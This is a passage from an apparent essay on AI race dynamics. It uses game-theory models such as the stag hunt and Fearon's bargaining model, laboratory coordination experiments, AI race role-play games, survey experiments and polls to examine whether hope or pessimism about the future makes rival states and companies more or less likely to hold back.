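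The weight reflects both patience and the chance of another round, so beliefs about the long run affect the decision in a second way. A government has a lot to lose by cheating now if it expects decades of dealings with its rival, but almost nothing if it expects the next breakthrough to end the contest. However patient the two sides are, mutual restraint breaks down if both think there is more than a two-thirds chance that the current round is the last.

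Even when restraint is stable in the repeated game, racing for ever is stable too, since holding back against a rival who always races only loses points. The choice between the two plans has the structure of a stag hunt. At δ = 1/2, two sides that follow the conditional plan each collect 8 points over the whole game, and two that always race collect 4. A conditional restrainer who meets a constant racer gets 2, and the racer gets 7. Restraint again needs confidence of 2/3. The general formula is 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), and it falls quickly as the future gains weight:

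| Weight on the next round | Confidence needed that the rival will cooperate conditionally |
| --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 67% |
| 3/4 | 29% |
| 9/10 | 11% |

A side that cares a great deal about the future can thus reasonably try restraint with a rival it mostly distrusts, because a betrayal hurts it for one round, while success benefits it for years. The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas that could end after any round. They found in 2011 that experienced players did not necessarily cooperate even when cooperation was stable in theory. That fits the table, in which the minimum weight of 1/3 is enough only for players who are completely sure of each other.

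### A longer future is also worth fighting over

The repeated game assumes that both sides already agree on what restraint means. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected that governments first have to settle the terms. Several treaties are nearly always possible, and each side prefers a different one. Two AI powers might both want a cap on computing power and still disagree about whose data centres have to close.

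In Fearon's model two states bargain over two possible deals, one better for each of them, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under whichever deal they choose. The bargaining is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Both pay the costs of non-cooperation while they wait. If they don't settle at once, the average wait is

D / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − D))

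where D is the difference between the better and the worse deal for each side, r is the rate at which the states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are what each loses per year without an agreement. Say the deals split a yearly benefit of 1 either 70–30 or 30–70, so that D is 0.4, and each side loses 0.1 a year without a deal. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year the average wait is five years, and at 5 per cent it is ten.

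Patient states may hold out longer for a better deal, for two reasons. The benefits of a better deal last for years, so they are worth more to a state that discounts the future less, and such a state also minds less about signing a year later. Patience can therefore delay an agreement, even though it makes the agreement easier to enforce. Fearon suggests that this explains the early arms competition of the Cold War better than theories that focus only on cheating.

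How much this matters for technology races depends on how much each side loses by waiting. If each side lost 0.5 a year without a deal, the patient states in the example would wait five years instead of ten. States that are hopeful about the distant future and alarmed by the present race might therefore agree sooner than states that are only hopeful. The model holds those losses constant, though, and in a race they could rise every year as the technology improves. The model also has outcomes in which one side gives way immediately, and Fearon acknowledges that real negotiators can usually find compromises between the two deals.

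States that think no deal could be enforced have no reason to negotiate seriously, so they may never attempt a treaty. This skews the historical record of serious negotiations toward those in which the parties already thought cheating was manageable.

### Which pessimism fulfils itself

Häggström uses this kind of reasoning when he claims that pessimism about restraint is more self-fulfilling than pessimism about alignment. The ability to coordinate, he writes, is "more or less constituted by the trust" that participants have in it. He therefore fears that Aschenbrenner's report will make coordination harder. In the stag hunt, the report's pessimism about China means setting q at zero, so racing scores 2 and restraint scores 0. If the United States then races, Beijing has reason to draw the same conclusion about Washington.

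The argument holds only if the game is a stag hunt, or a repeated game in which future rounds matter enough to the players. If China's leaders would gain by racing while the other side held back, and expect the contest to end soon, then Aschenbrenner's pessimism is accurate and hope would only give them the lead. Häggström objects to undue pessimism, but showing that the pessimism is undue requires evidence about how China's leaders rank the outcomes.

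Häggström concedes that pessimism about alignment could also be somewhat self-fulfilling, by demoralising researchers. But he expects them to keep working on alignment because a solution would be enormously useful and the nature of intelligence is one of the most interesting questions. He had once wished that Yudkowsky would voice his despair with more humility. He changed his mind after seeing a graph by Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that showed the possible difficulty of alignment on a scale from trivial through "steam engine" and "Apollo project" to impossible. People who don't know how hard the problem is may choose the wrong methods, so an expert who hides a gloomy judgement could contribute to the release of a system that looked safe in the laboratory but wasn't.

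Beliefs about rivals and beliefs about technical safety differ in how many are self-consistent, meaning that the outcome matches the belief once everybody holds it. In the stag hunt, two beliefs are self-consistent, because everyone restrains if all are certain of restraint and everyone races if all are certain of racing. (A third, at exactly 2/3, is unstable.) For technical safety, suppose a system's chance of being safe rises steadily from 30 per cent if researchers despair to 60 per cent if they are fully confident. Morale has a large effect, but only one belief is self-consistent, at about 43 per cent. If confidence instead makes developers careless, so that the chance falls steadily from 90 per cent under complete despair to 40 per cent under complete confidence, the only self-consistent belief is 60 per cent. In either case, a forecaster can find that value by ordinary investigation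 and correction.

When several beliefs are self-consistent, meaning that each would come true if people held it, evidence about the payoffs can be used to identify them but not to choose between them. Two forecasters studying the same stag hunt could publish opposite predictions, and whichever one the players believed would come true. A belief can also make itself true without being announced. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* gives the example of people who become more confident by believing that they are. The researcher Abram Demski explored the problem of choosing between such beliefs in two posts on that forum. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a story about a prediction machine whose forecasts affect the events they describe, so accuracy alone doesn't determine what it should forecast. *FixDT* (2023) considers a decision rule that chooses the self-consistent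 belief with the best results.

That rule suits someone whose belief determines the outcome, which is seldom true of one laboratory among several. If its rivals already expect a race, their expectation is a fact the laboratory can investigate. If it alone adopts the better belief, it gets the 0 in the table. Only the group, or someone who can change the whole group's expectations at once, can choose between self-consistent beliefs.

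### Testing trust with students

Economists have run these games in laboratories with real money at stake. The best-known series, reported in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), used a version of the stag hunt with seven levels of effort. Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991) gives the fullest figures for the argument here.

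In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own effort. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round, the experimenters usually announced only the lowest effort. The players were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, who could earn about $6 to $35 in a typical two-hour session.

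In groups of 14 to 16, effort choices varied widely in the first round and then fell. Within ten rounds 72 per cent of players had reached the lowest effort, although everybody would have earned nearly twice as much if all had chosen the highest, 7. The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. In the first round after this change 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth 96 per cent did, which suggests that they had understood the game all along. When effort became costly again, 84 per cent had returned to the lowest level within five rounds.

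Some of the same students, who had just seen trust collapse in a large group, then played in pairs with the same pay table. Of those who kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed each round, choices drifted with no clear trend. The conditions differed in how many others each student had to rely on and whether a partner would still be there to respond to their choices.

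For a player choosing between effort levels 7 and 1, 7 is the better choice if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that everyone else will choose it too. The larger the group, the more confident the player must be in each of the others. With one partner, the player needs 50 per cent confidence in that person. With four others who decide independently, the player needs 84 per cent confidence in each, and with fifteen, more than 95 per cent. Crawford observes that most people seem to think high effort is a good bet in small groups but not in large ones, and that these beliefs are self-confirming.

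In a second set of experiments, the same team paid players according to the middle effort in the group, with a penalty for being far from it, so one timid player could no longer drag down everyone else's pay. With few exceptions, groups settled within five or ten rounds at the middle level chosen in their first round, which differed from group to group. Early expectations lasted in these groups, whether high or low, whereas in the large groups whose pay depended on the lowest effort, effort fell even after a promising start.

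Which version a technology race resembles depends on how much damage one defector can do. An arms limit that survives a few small violations is closer to the second version. A race in which a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe or take a decisive lead is closer to the first. In that case, general optimism would do little to sustain restraint among many companies, and having fewer competitors with longer relationships would help more.

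### Can an announcement change what people expect?

The groups in those experiments formed their expectations from experience. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, tested whether a public statement with no information in it could shape expectations too. They set up a small market with two self-consistent prices, in which five buyers and five sellers traded goods. The buyers' values and the sellers' costs were high if the market price turned out high, and low if it turned out low. Before each trading period, the experimenters tossed a coin in public and announced either "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low", and everyone knew that the coin had decided which.

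Traders followed the announcement every time when they submitted sealed bids and a single price cleared the market, but only occasionally when they could see each other's offers as they came in. Some traders did better at the high price and some at the low one, and the live market gave them a chance to push the price their way. The effect disappeared when the forecasts were changed to "sunshine" and "rain", because nobody could be sure what the others would take the words to mean.

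In *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2019) made arbitrary announcements in an experimental economy where the high outcome paid better than the low one. Some groups followed the announcements, even when this moved them to the outcome that paid less. Others settled at the high or low outcome and stayed there.

Common knowledge of the signal appears to matter. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer had pairs of players choose numbers between 0 and 100 and paid them more the closer their numbers were. Without a signal, the players settled on 50. They followed a random public signal of 0 or 100, but returned to 50 when each also received a private signal.

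So a public story about the future can determine which outcome people reach even if it contains no evidence, provided they share an understanding of how to act on it. This supports the more ambitious claim about hope, and it applies equally to a race narrative. But the traders gave up little by following the coin, and the effect weakened once they could watch each other and had opposed interests, as is usual for rival companies and states. "A good future for everyone" is also closer to "sunshine" than to "the forecast is high", since it doesn't specify who should do what.

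### From students to states

In *Experimental Macroeconomics*, a survey of experiments on whole-economy questions, Duffy (2006) says that generalizing from a small laboratory group to a large system is perhaps the most difficult methodological issue in the field. One of his replies is that laboratory experiments can establish causes. When Van Huyck and colleagues changed the cost of effort, effort changed too, whereas historians cannot rerun an arms race with one payoff changed. Duffy also replies that, in many kinds of market, groups of five to ten people with practice behave much as theory predicts large groups will.

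The small sums in these experiments matter less than the proportions between payoffs. If every payoff in the stag hunt were a billion times larger, the threshold would still be 2/3, at least for a player who goes by average results. But the proportions are different for states, because losing a country's independence is a much larger loss, relative to the gains from cooperation, than losing a dollar. If restraining alone scored −10 instead of 0, the confidence a player would need that the other will also restrain would rise from 67 to 92 per cent. The experiments therefore probably overstate how readily governments would trust each other.

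Other differences between the experiments and governments point in different directions. The Texas students could not talk, inspect each other's choices or sign anything, whereas governments can do all of these, even if talk alone does not bind them. Experience is another difference, and its effect depends on the game. Duffy reports that in laboratory asset markets, first-time traders produce price bubbles and crashes, and experienced ones mostly don't. Practice did not help the large groups in the effort games, where players who had already seen one collapse produced another more quickly. Every player in these experiments read the payoffs from a sheet of paper, but officials have to guess their own payoffs as well as their rival's, and may disagree with colleagues about which game they are in.

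The experiments are therefore good evidence that expectations alone can lead a group to a good or bad outcome, and that group size, repetition and how much players lose when others let them down affect the outcome. The specific percentages can't be used to predict how Washington or Beijing would behave.

### Role-playing an AI race

A role-play exercise is closer to the real setting, though much less controlled. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies competing to build AI that would transform society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. They negotiate, take open or secret actions, and divide their researchers between capability and safety. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July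 2024, usually with eight to twelve people.

When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally, and teams signed agreements to stop dangerous research but continued it in secret. Negotiations begun near the end of a game usually failed for lack of time, and hasty agreements often ended in defections followed by cyber or military conflict. Prospects were best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on strict verification. This is roughly what one would expect from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since few rounds remain late in the game to punish cheating.

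The designers' assumptions may account for much of the pattern. The recollections came from three facilitators who had all helped design the game, decided during play what players' actions achieved, and co-written the paper. Written reports existed for only 17 of the 43 games. The designers built the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and one stated purpose of the game was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Many players worked on AI or were training to, and often came from circles concerned about its dangers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

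Some evidence supports role-play as a way to anticipate conflicts. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, cite research in which people who played the parties in a real dispute predicted its decisions much more accurately than experts or novices who only imagined themselves in another's place. They also cite an experiment in which people given identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on their assigned role. If that holds outside the laboratory, a defence minister and a trade minister might expect different things from the same rival because of their jobs. The AI games cannot test this because the facilitators recorded what teams did and which themes came up, but did not measure what each team expected of the others before it moved.

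## Experiments that show people a picture of the future

Survey experiments start with expectations, unlike the AI role-plays. Researchers randomly assign people to read different accounts of the future, then ask them all the same questions. Because the assignment is random, any difference in the answers that is too large to be luck must come from the reading. This tests whether a picture of the future changes what people want done. Some experiments also test whether people will act on those preferences, usually by giving them money to donate.

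### Messages about an arms race

The closest test of whether hope makes people less keen on racing is several years old. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told 2,000 respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the two countries. A control group read nothing more. The others also read one of three short news articles:

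- A nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- An article on the risks of a race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- A "common humanity" article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilisation.

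Respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

The article on risks lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent but did not clearly change support for cooperation. The other two articles, including one that appealed to shared humanity, had little effect on either answer.

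That result is weaker evidence against hope than it first appears. Both the Musk and the Hawking articles warned of war, so the comparison between them depends partly on who was speaking. Hawking also described how people ought to use AI, without predicting that they would use it that way. No participant read that the losing country would do well afterwards or that China was likely to hold back, so the experiment didn't test hope about sharing or coordination. Even the control group had read that a race was beginning, so the nationalist article may have added little.

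Americans on average weakly agreed with both statements, but their answers to the two were almost unrelated. The correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other. Among people who had read about the risks, it was still only −0.12 (*Appendix C* of the same report). Many respondents evidently saw no conflict between cooperating with China and building up military AI in case China got ahead. Support for cooperation in a survey is therefore poor evidence that someone would accept a slower national programme.

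Later work on this question is more limited. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 39 per cent of respondents supported developing AI weapons, but 53 per cent did if another country was building them. That fits the idea that people's views depend on what they expect of rivals, although Gallup did not compare randomly chosen groups.

A small pilot on LessWrong, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, did use random groups, with 42 members of the forum's Telegram channel. About half of them first imagined being President of the United States. China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, China was about to hand it control of its military, and advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike. Everyone then estimated the chances of four agreements between the two countries within the next hundred years:

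| Agreement | No scenario | After the scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not using AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust joint pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Moving most AI research into a joint project | 13% | 20% |

If the effect is real, a frightening story surprisingly made people more hopeful about coordination, perhaps because imagining the brink of disaster makes an agreement seem more necessary and therefore more likely. But with about 20 people in each group, a few unusual answers could produce differences this large, and a similar scenario later tested on 40 Americans did not significantly change their attitudes to cooperation. Even among those who read the scenario, 38 per cent authorised the strike.

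### How vivid, and how distant

Other experiments show that a warning's effect depends on what it warns of and how close the danger feels, so Zhang and Dafoe's results don't establish that fear works and hope doesn't. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, while human extinction had the least in every demographic group. The warning of a war with China may have moved Zhang and Dafoe's respondents because they could picture such a war.

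*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments on making remote risks easier to picture. Some participants wrote a story about their own lives under a different policy, while an AI system supplied concrete detail as they typed. Others read an expert's story on the same topic or used the system to write about something unrelated. In an experiment on satellite cybersecurity with 894 people, writing the personal story moved policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations more than reading the expert's story did, and by 0.67 more than unrelated writing. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and half of one is a large effect in this kind of research.) In the other experiment, on science funding with 1,007 people, the differences were 0.16 and 0.10, and the second could have been due to chance. The effect may have been larger for satellite cybersecurity because few people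 have settled opinions about satellites.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of the far future distracts people from present problems, as critics sometimes claim. In three experiments, 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe remained just as concerned about immediate harms. At least in the short run, then, a picture of the long-run future can add to people's concerns without displacing others.

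### Hopeful and gloomy speeches

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, conducted in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician said that automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote them and keep the country at the cutting edge. In the pessimistic version, the politician said that they would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. A control group read no statement. In that group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 per cent said they would sign one of three online petitions about them.

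| Statement | Change in wanting politicians to intervene | Change in willingness to sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The optimistic statement slightly reduced support for intervention, by about 26 readers in every thousand. The entire shift came from people who had earlier given a pessimistic view of AI's effect on work. Willingness to sign fell mainly for the pessimistic petition. These results are roughly what one would expect from hope about safety.

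The result has several limits. Each statement combined a forecast with a promised policy, so readers may have responded to the politician's proposal and ignored the forecast. "Intervention" can also mean promoting a technology. The optimistic statement raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points, but all three statements slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies. The optimistic statement was about jobs at home and included no foreign rival. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people a couple of months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention. Reading one statement is also very different from how executives and officials usually form a view of the future, which takes years of conversation with people who share it.

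Almost 43 per cent of the whole sample said they intended to sign one of the petitions, but only about 3 per cent did.

### Liking a future and working for it

The futures in these experiments differed in how good they were. *Greens or space invaders*, by Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, compared two utopian cities that were about equally attractive but different in kind, and found that they had very different effects on what readers wanted to do. The study asked 124 people recruited online to imagine living in one of the cities or, in a control group, to describe an ordinary day. The Green city ran on clean energy, looked after its plants and animals, and had just enough for nobody to be poor. The Sci-Fi city had advanced computers and robots that met almost every human need and desire, and everyone had access to material wealth. The Sci-Fi city is close to the future Drexler describes,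 in which there are far greater resources and everyone gets a share.

Readers liked the two cities about equally, at 5.0 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, reading about either city made people no more eager to change society than describing an ordinary day did. But people who liked the Green city wanted more change than people who disliked it, and were more likely to give part of a one-dollar bonus to the Sierra Club, an environmental charity. Liking the Sci-Fi city was not reliably linked to wanting change or giving money.

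Fernando and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 288 people, to find the reason. People who read about the Green city said they were more likely than the Sci-Fi readers or the control group to sign a petition, donate or take other environmental action. They also agreed more strongly that ordinary people could help create the society they had read about, a belief psychologists call participative efficacy. That belief statistically explained part of the Green city's effect on how much readers wanted to protect the environment, and it explained more among those who liked the city. The researchers suggest that many people expect technology to advance regardless of what they do, and see little role for themselves in inventing it.

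The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. The experimenters varied the city people saw but did not separately vary the belief about ordinary people, so something else about the Green city may have produced both the belief and the motivation. Most of the second experiment's measures concerned the environment, which favored the Green city. The groups did not differ in how much they wanted to improve the economy.

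Even so, the explanation could be a problem for people who hope to calm a technology race with a vision of abundance. Engineers at AI laboratories have good reason to feel they can help build the Sci-Fi city. If feeling able to contribute is what makes people work toward a future they like, a picture that doesn't motivate the public could still lead developers to work faster. This is a conjecture, since none of the participants was chosen for being a developer.

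The passivity of the Sci-Fi readers is consistent with the idea that hope of shared abundance reduces the appeal of racing. Fernando and colleagues measured the desire to change society, but not how much people cared about who got to the future first. Someone who expects abundance for everyone might do nothing to bring it about and also stop caring whether their own country wins. The result does suggest that such hope, by itself, won't lead many people to campaign for a treaty.

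A less extravagant vision may also work better. Fernando and colleagues cite research across several countries in which people put the ideal level of good things, including health, freedom and technological advance, at roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the maximum. In their own earlier work, people who imagined an ideal society of their own choosing became more motivated to change the real one. They liked the society they imagined because they had chosen it, and they may also have seen something for them to do in it.

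### Expecting better people

Readers also thought the Sci-Fi city was less warm than their own everyday lives. Eight studies in *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013), with 595 people in total, suggest that this weakness may matter a good deal. Participants imagined society in 2050 after some change, such as successful action on climate change, looser abortion laws, legal marijuana or a shift in the power of religious groups. They then rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, education, technology, values and the character of its people.

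Across all these topics, participants' present attitudes and intentions were consistently related only to whether they expected people in the future to be warmer and more moral. Expectations of better technology or less crime were only sometimes related to them.

A promise of wealth may therefore leave out what people respond to most. Expected kindness is also closer to the beliefs that matter in a race, because a loser who hopes to share in the gains is relying on the winner's character. But Bain and colleagues found an association, which could arise because people who already favour a change imagine that it will make everyone nicer. None of the scenarios involved a rival country or company, and the researchers measured attitudes and intentions, such as willingness to vote for a Muslim politician.

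### When the good future seems to be on its way

People who expect a good outcome may also decide that it doesn't need their help. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, studied one form of this expectation, the belief that other people will come to share one's own opinions. They asked 254 Americans about nine subjects, from abortion to soft drinks, and the belief appeared in all nine. For example, 91 per cent of people who wanted easier access to abortion thought that more Americans would prefer easier access in 20 years, compared with 47 per cent of those who wanted access to be harder. In a survey of China, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, 62 per cent of respondents expected their fellow citizens to move towards their own political position, compared with the roughly 33 per cent that random guessing would have produced.

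The belief resembles the hope that rivals will coordinate. An official who assumes that the other side will eventually see the danger of a race has less reason to begin a difficult negotiation now. Rogers and colleagues similarly suggest that governments may postpone hard decisions because they expect later legislators to agree with them.

In a further study with 208 participants, 96 per cent of those who expected opinion on marijuana to move their way also expected the law to follow, compared with 60 per cent for military spending. People may therefore be more hopeful about what the public will come to think than about what governments will do.

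Rogers and colleagues tested whether confidence reduces effort during a real election. In June 2014 the Democratic Governors Association emailed 660,542 people on its fundraising list about the Florida governor's race. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the Democrats were leading 44 to 40 in a new poll. The rest read about another real poll, in which the Democrats were trailing 41 to 42. In an earlier check with 352 other Democrats, 95 per cent of those who read about a favourable poll thought their candidate was more likely to win, compared with 13 per cent of those who read about an unfavourable one.

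The good news brought in fewer donors and less money:

| | Told they were leading | Told they were losing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipients | 330,302 | 330,240 |
| Opened the email | 12.05% | 12.33% |
| Clicked the donation link | 0.25% | 0.30% |
| Number of donors | 145 | 196 |
| Total given | $2,954.50 | $4,413.00 |

The email about a lead produced 26 per cent fewer donors and a third less money. The absolute difference in donors is tiny, about 15 per 100,000 emails, because hardly anyone donates in response to such messages. The fall in donors is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for the fall in money is weaker.

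This experiment is the best evidence that a hopeful belief can lead people to do less, since recipients were spending their own money without knowing that anyone was studying them. However, no group received a neutral email, so the results don't show whether good news made people complacent or bad news alarmed them into giving. The emails also differed in the rest of their wording, with one group reading about protecting a lead and the other about turning things around. The future they described was an election a few months away, with a clear winner and loser.

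In a technology race, complacency could be harmful or helpful, depending on what people are complacent about. The Florida donors who relaxed gave less towards winning. A laboratory head who feels safely ahead might likewise slow down and test more, which would be a form of restraint. But a diplomat who is confident that the rival will hold back might put off the inspections needed to make sure of it. Rogers and colleagues did not study laboratory heads or diplomats, but their result is a reason to ask what kind of work any hopeful belief makes seem unnecessary.

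In 2002, Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer published research that distinguished expecting a good outcome from fantasising about one. *Fearing the Future?* (Monroe, Ainsworth and colleagues, 2017) cites that work as evidence that optimistic fantasies harm performance when people are not sufficiently aware of the obstacles. It also cites research in which picturing a desired outcome encouraged people to pursue it. The difference may be whether the image includes the difficulties. A vision of a peaceful and abundant century that leaves out how rivals would verify a treaty is closer to the kind of fantasy Oettingen and Mayer warned about.

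### Generosity in public, caution in private

Psychologists disagree about how merely thinking about the future affects cooperation. Sjåstad found that it makes people more generous, while Monroe and colleagues found that it makes them less trusting.

*Short-sighted greed?* (Sjåstad, 2019) reports three experiments with 1,082 people in all. Some participants focused on the immediate benefits of their choices and others on the long-run benefits. They then imagined having $100 and decided how much to give to a stranger or a charity. In the first experiment, the future-focused group gave the stranger $28.82 on average and the present-focused group $20.80, a difference of a third of a standard deviation. Participants had read that their name and photograph would accompany the decision.

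In the second experiment, with 410 people, future-focused participants again gave more than the others when names and faces were attached to the choice ($27.67 against $20.34). When the choice was anonymous, they gave slightly less ($21.00 against $23.65), although that difference could be due to chance. A third experiment, with 472 people, repeated the public result with gifts to a charity. Its future-focused participants also said they worried more about what others would think of them, so thinking ahead apparently made people more aware of their reputations. All the gifts were hypothetical, however, and people may be less generous with real money.

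Monroe and colleagues measured trust in an experiment with 69 psychology students. Half of the students rewrote sentences about the future in their own words, and half rewrote sentences about the present. In a series of games, each student then received $10 and chose how much to send to a partner. The experimenters multiplied that amount by four, and the partner decided how much to return. One of the decisions would be played for real money. Students who had rewritten sentences about the future sent less, whether or not the partner looked trustworthy in a photograph.

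In another of their experiments, 187 people wrote a letter either to their present self or to themselves in ten years' time, and then chose between hypothetical investments. Those who wrote to their future selves preferred slightly safer investments (4.4 on a ten-point risk scale, compared with 4.9 for the other group). About three-quarters of them had written about happy prospects such as marriage or professional success, which suggests that writing optimistically about the future doesn't necessarily make people willing to take risks.

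The trust result needs to be repeated with a larger sample before anyone relies on it. Monroe and colleagues planned their sample around an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, but a simple two-group comparison needs about 350 people to detect an effect that small 80% of the time. Sjåstad's public result is better supported because it appeared three times, once in a preregistered test.

Taken at face value, the two sets of findings are compatible. Sjåstad's participants could improve their reputations by giving, and nobody could cheat them. Monroe's students stood to lose money if a stranger kept it, and they played only one round, so they had no continuing relationship to protect. Restraint in a technology race involves both reputation and trust. A company that publicly delays a product may improve its reputation with customers and regulators, and a long view might encourage that. But in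 a stag hunt each side also has to trust a rival that could take advantage, and a long view might make leaders more wary of doing so. If so, thinking about the future would encourage leaders to make visible promises more than it would encourage them to rely on anyone else's.

Both researchers changed how much people thought about the future but let them decide whether it looked good, so neither tested hope itself.

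### Studies of developers, and studies of restraint

Nearly all participants in these experiments were members of the public, students or people who answer online surveys for small payments. The experiments mostly measured opinions, intentions and small gifts. An executive deciding on a launch date has far more information, has far more to gain or lose, and has colleagues who would object if one article changed the executive's mind.

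AI researchers occasionally take part in these experiments. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked them to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning that it could feel or perceive things. Of the 178 researchers who answered the basic version, 54 per cent supported the project and 20 per cent opposed it. Among 179 others, who answered a version without safeguards, 22 per cent supported it and 56 per cent opposed it. A short description of a future project can therefore change what experts say they would accept, and by much more than the articles and speeches changed the public's opinions. But researchers risk nothing by opposing an imaginary project. The scenario also varied the safeguards on one company's project, and left out rival companies and what would happen to those who lost.

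*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) came closer to measuring restraint. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately but built up a risk of loss. Unsafe choices were linked to early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, and a taste for risk alone could not explain them. The experimenters set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent but kept the competition the same. To test hope about sharing, they would have had to tell some pairs that the loser would still do well, and see whether those players feared falling behind less.

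## Surveys and savings data

If hope makes people less competitive outside the laboratory, those who already expect a better or longer future should care less about winning. Researchers can check this with opinion polls and savings data.

### How much the public wants to win

Americans' answers about US leadership in AI depend heavily on whether the question mentions a cost. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. Forty-three per cent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked a panel of 2,000 a similar question, with answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Thirty-seven per cent chose 10, and 72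 per cent chose 6 or higher.

RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. Pew's figures seem to show weaker support, but if "somewhat" answers count as support, the total is 77 per cent, close to RAND's 72. Analysts can describe the same opinions as national determination or as a mild preference, depending on which answers they count. Neither question covered what people would give up for the country to lead.

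*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if these might let China take the lead. In a Change Research survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025, a majority also preferred stricter rules, even if American companies became less competitive. But most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's progress.

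Voters can want both the lead and stricter rules and still rank one above the other, much as Zhang and Dafoe's respondents saw little conflict between military investment and cooperation. A politician could accurately cite RAND as evidence that the public favours racing and Change Research as evidence that it favours restraint. The Change Research question presented losing the lead only as a possible result of stricter rules, so it doesn't show how many voters would accept a certain loss.

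### Whether expectations explain the ranking

None of these surveys reports whether people who expect a better future care less about leading. Pew came closest, because it also asked whether AI would change the gap between rich and poor countries. Fifty-one per cent expected the gap to grow and only 7 per cent expected it to shrink. Someone who expects it to grow has little hope about sharing, at least between countries. If that made people keener to win, the groups most worried about the gap should also put most weight on American leadership:

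| Group | Leading is extremely or very important | AI will widen the gap between countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a bachelor's degree | 50% | 62% |
| Without one | 39% | 46% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 54% | 45% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 34% | 60% |

The differences by education fit the prediction, but the differences by party contradict it. Group averages can't settle whether the prediction is right, because the graduates who worry about inequality may not be the ones who want the United States to lead. An American might also expect poor countries to fall behind without thinking that the United States would fall behind too if China won.

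RAND found that people who said they were more familiar with AI valued American leadership more, after controlling for sex, education and age. They were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND suggests that they want to seize the technology's opportunities. If so, enthusiasm about AI makes winning more attractive, just as the larger prize led the laboratory head to resume racing. But familiarity is a poor measure of hope, because someone can know a lot about AI and dread it.

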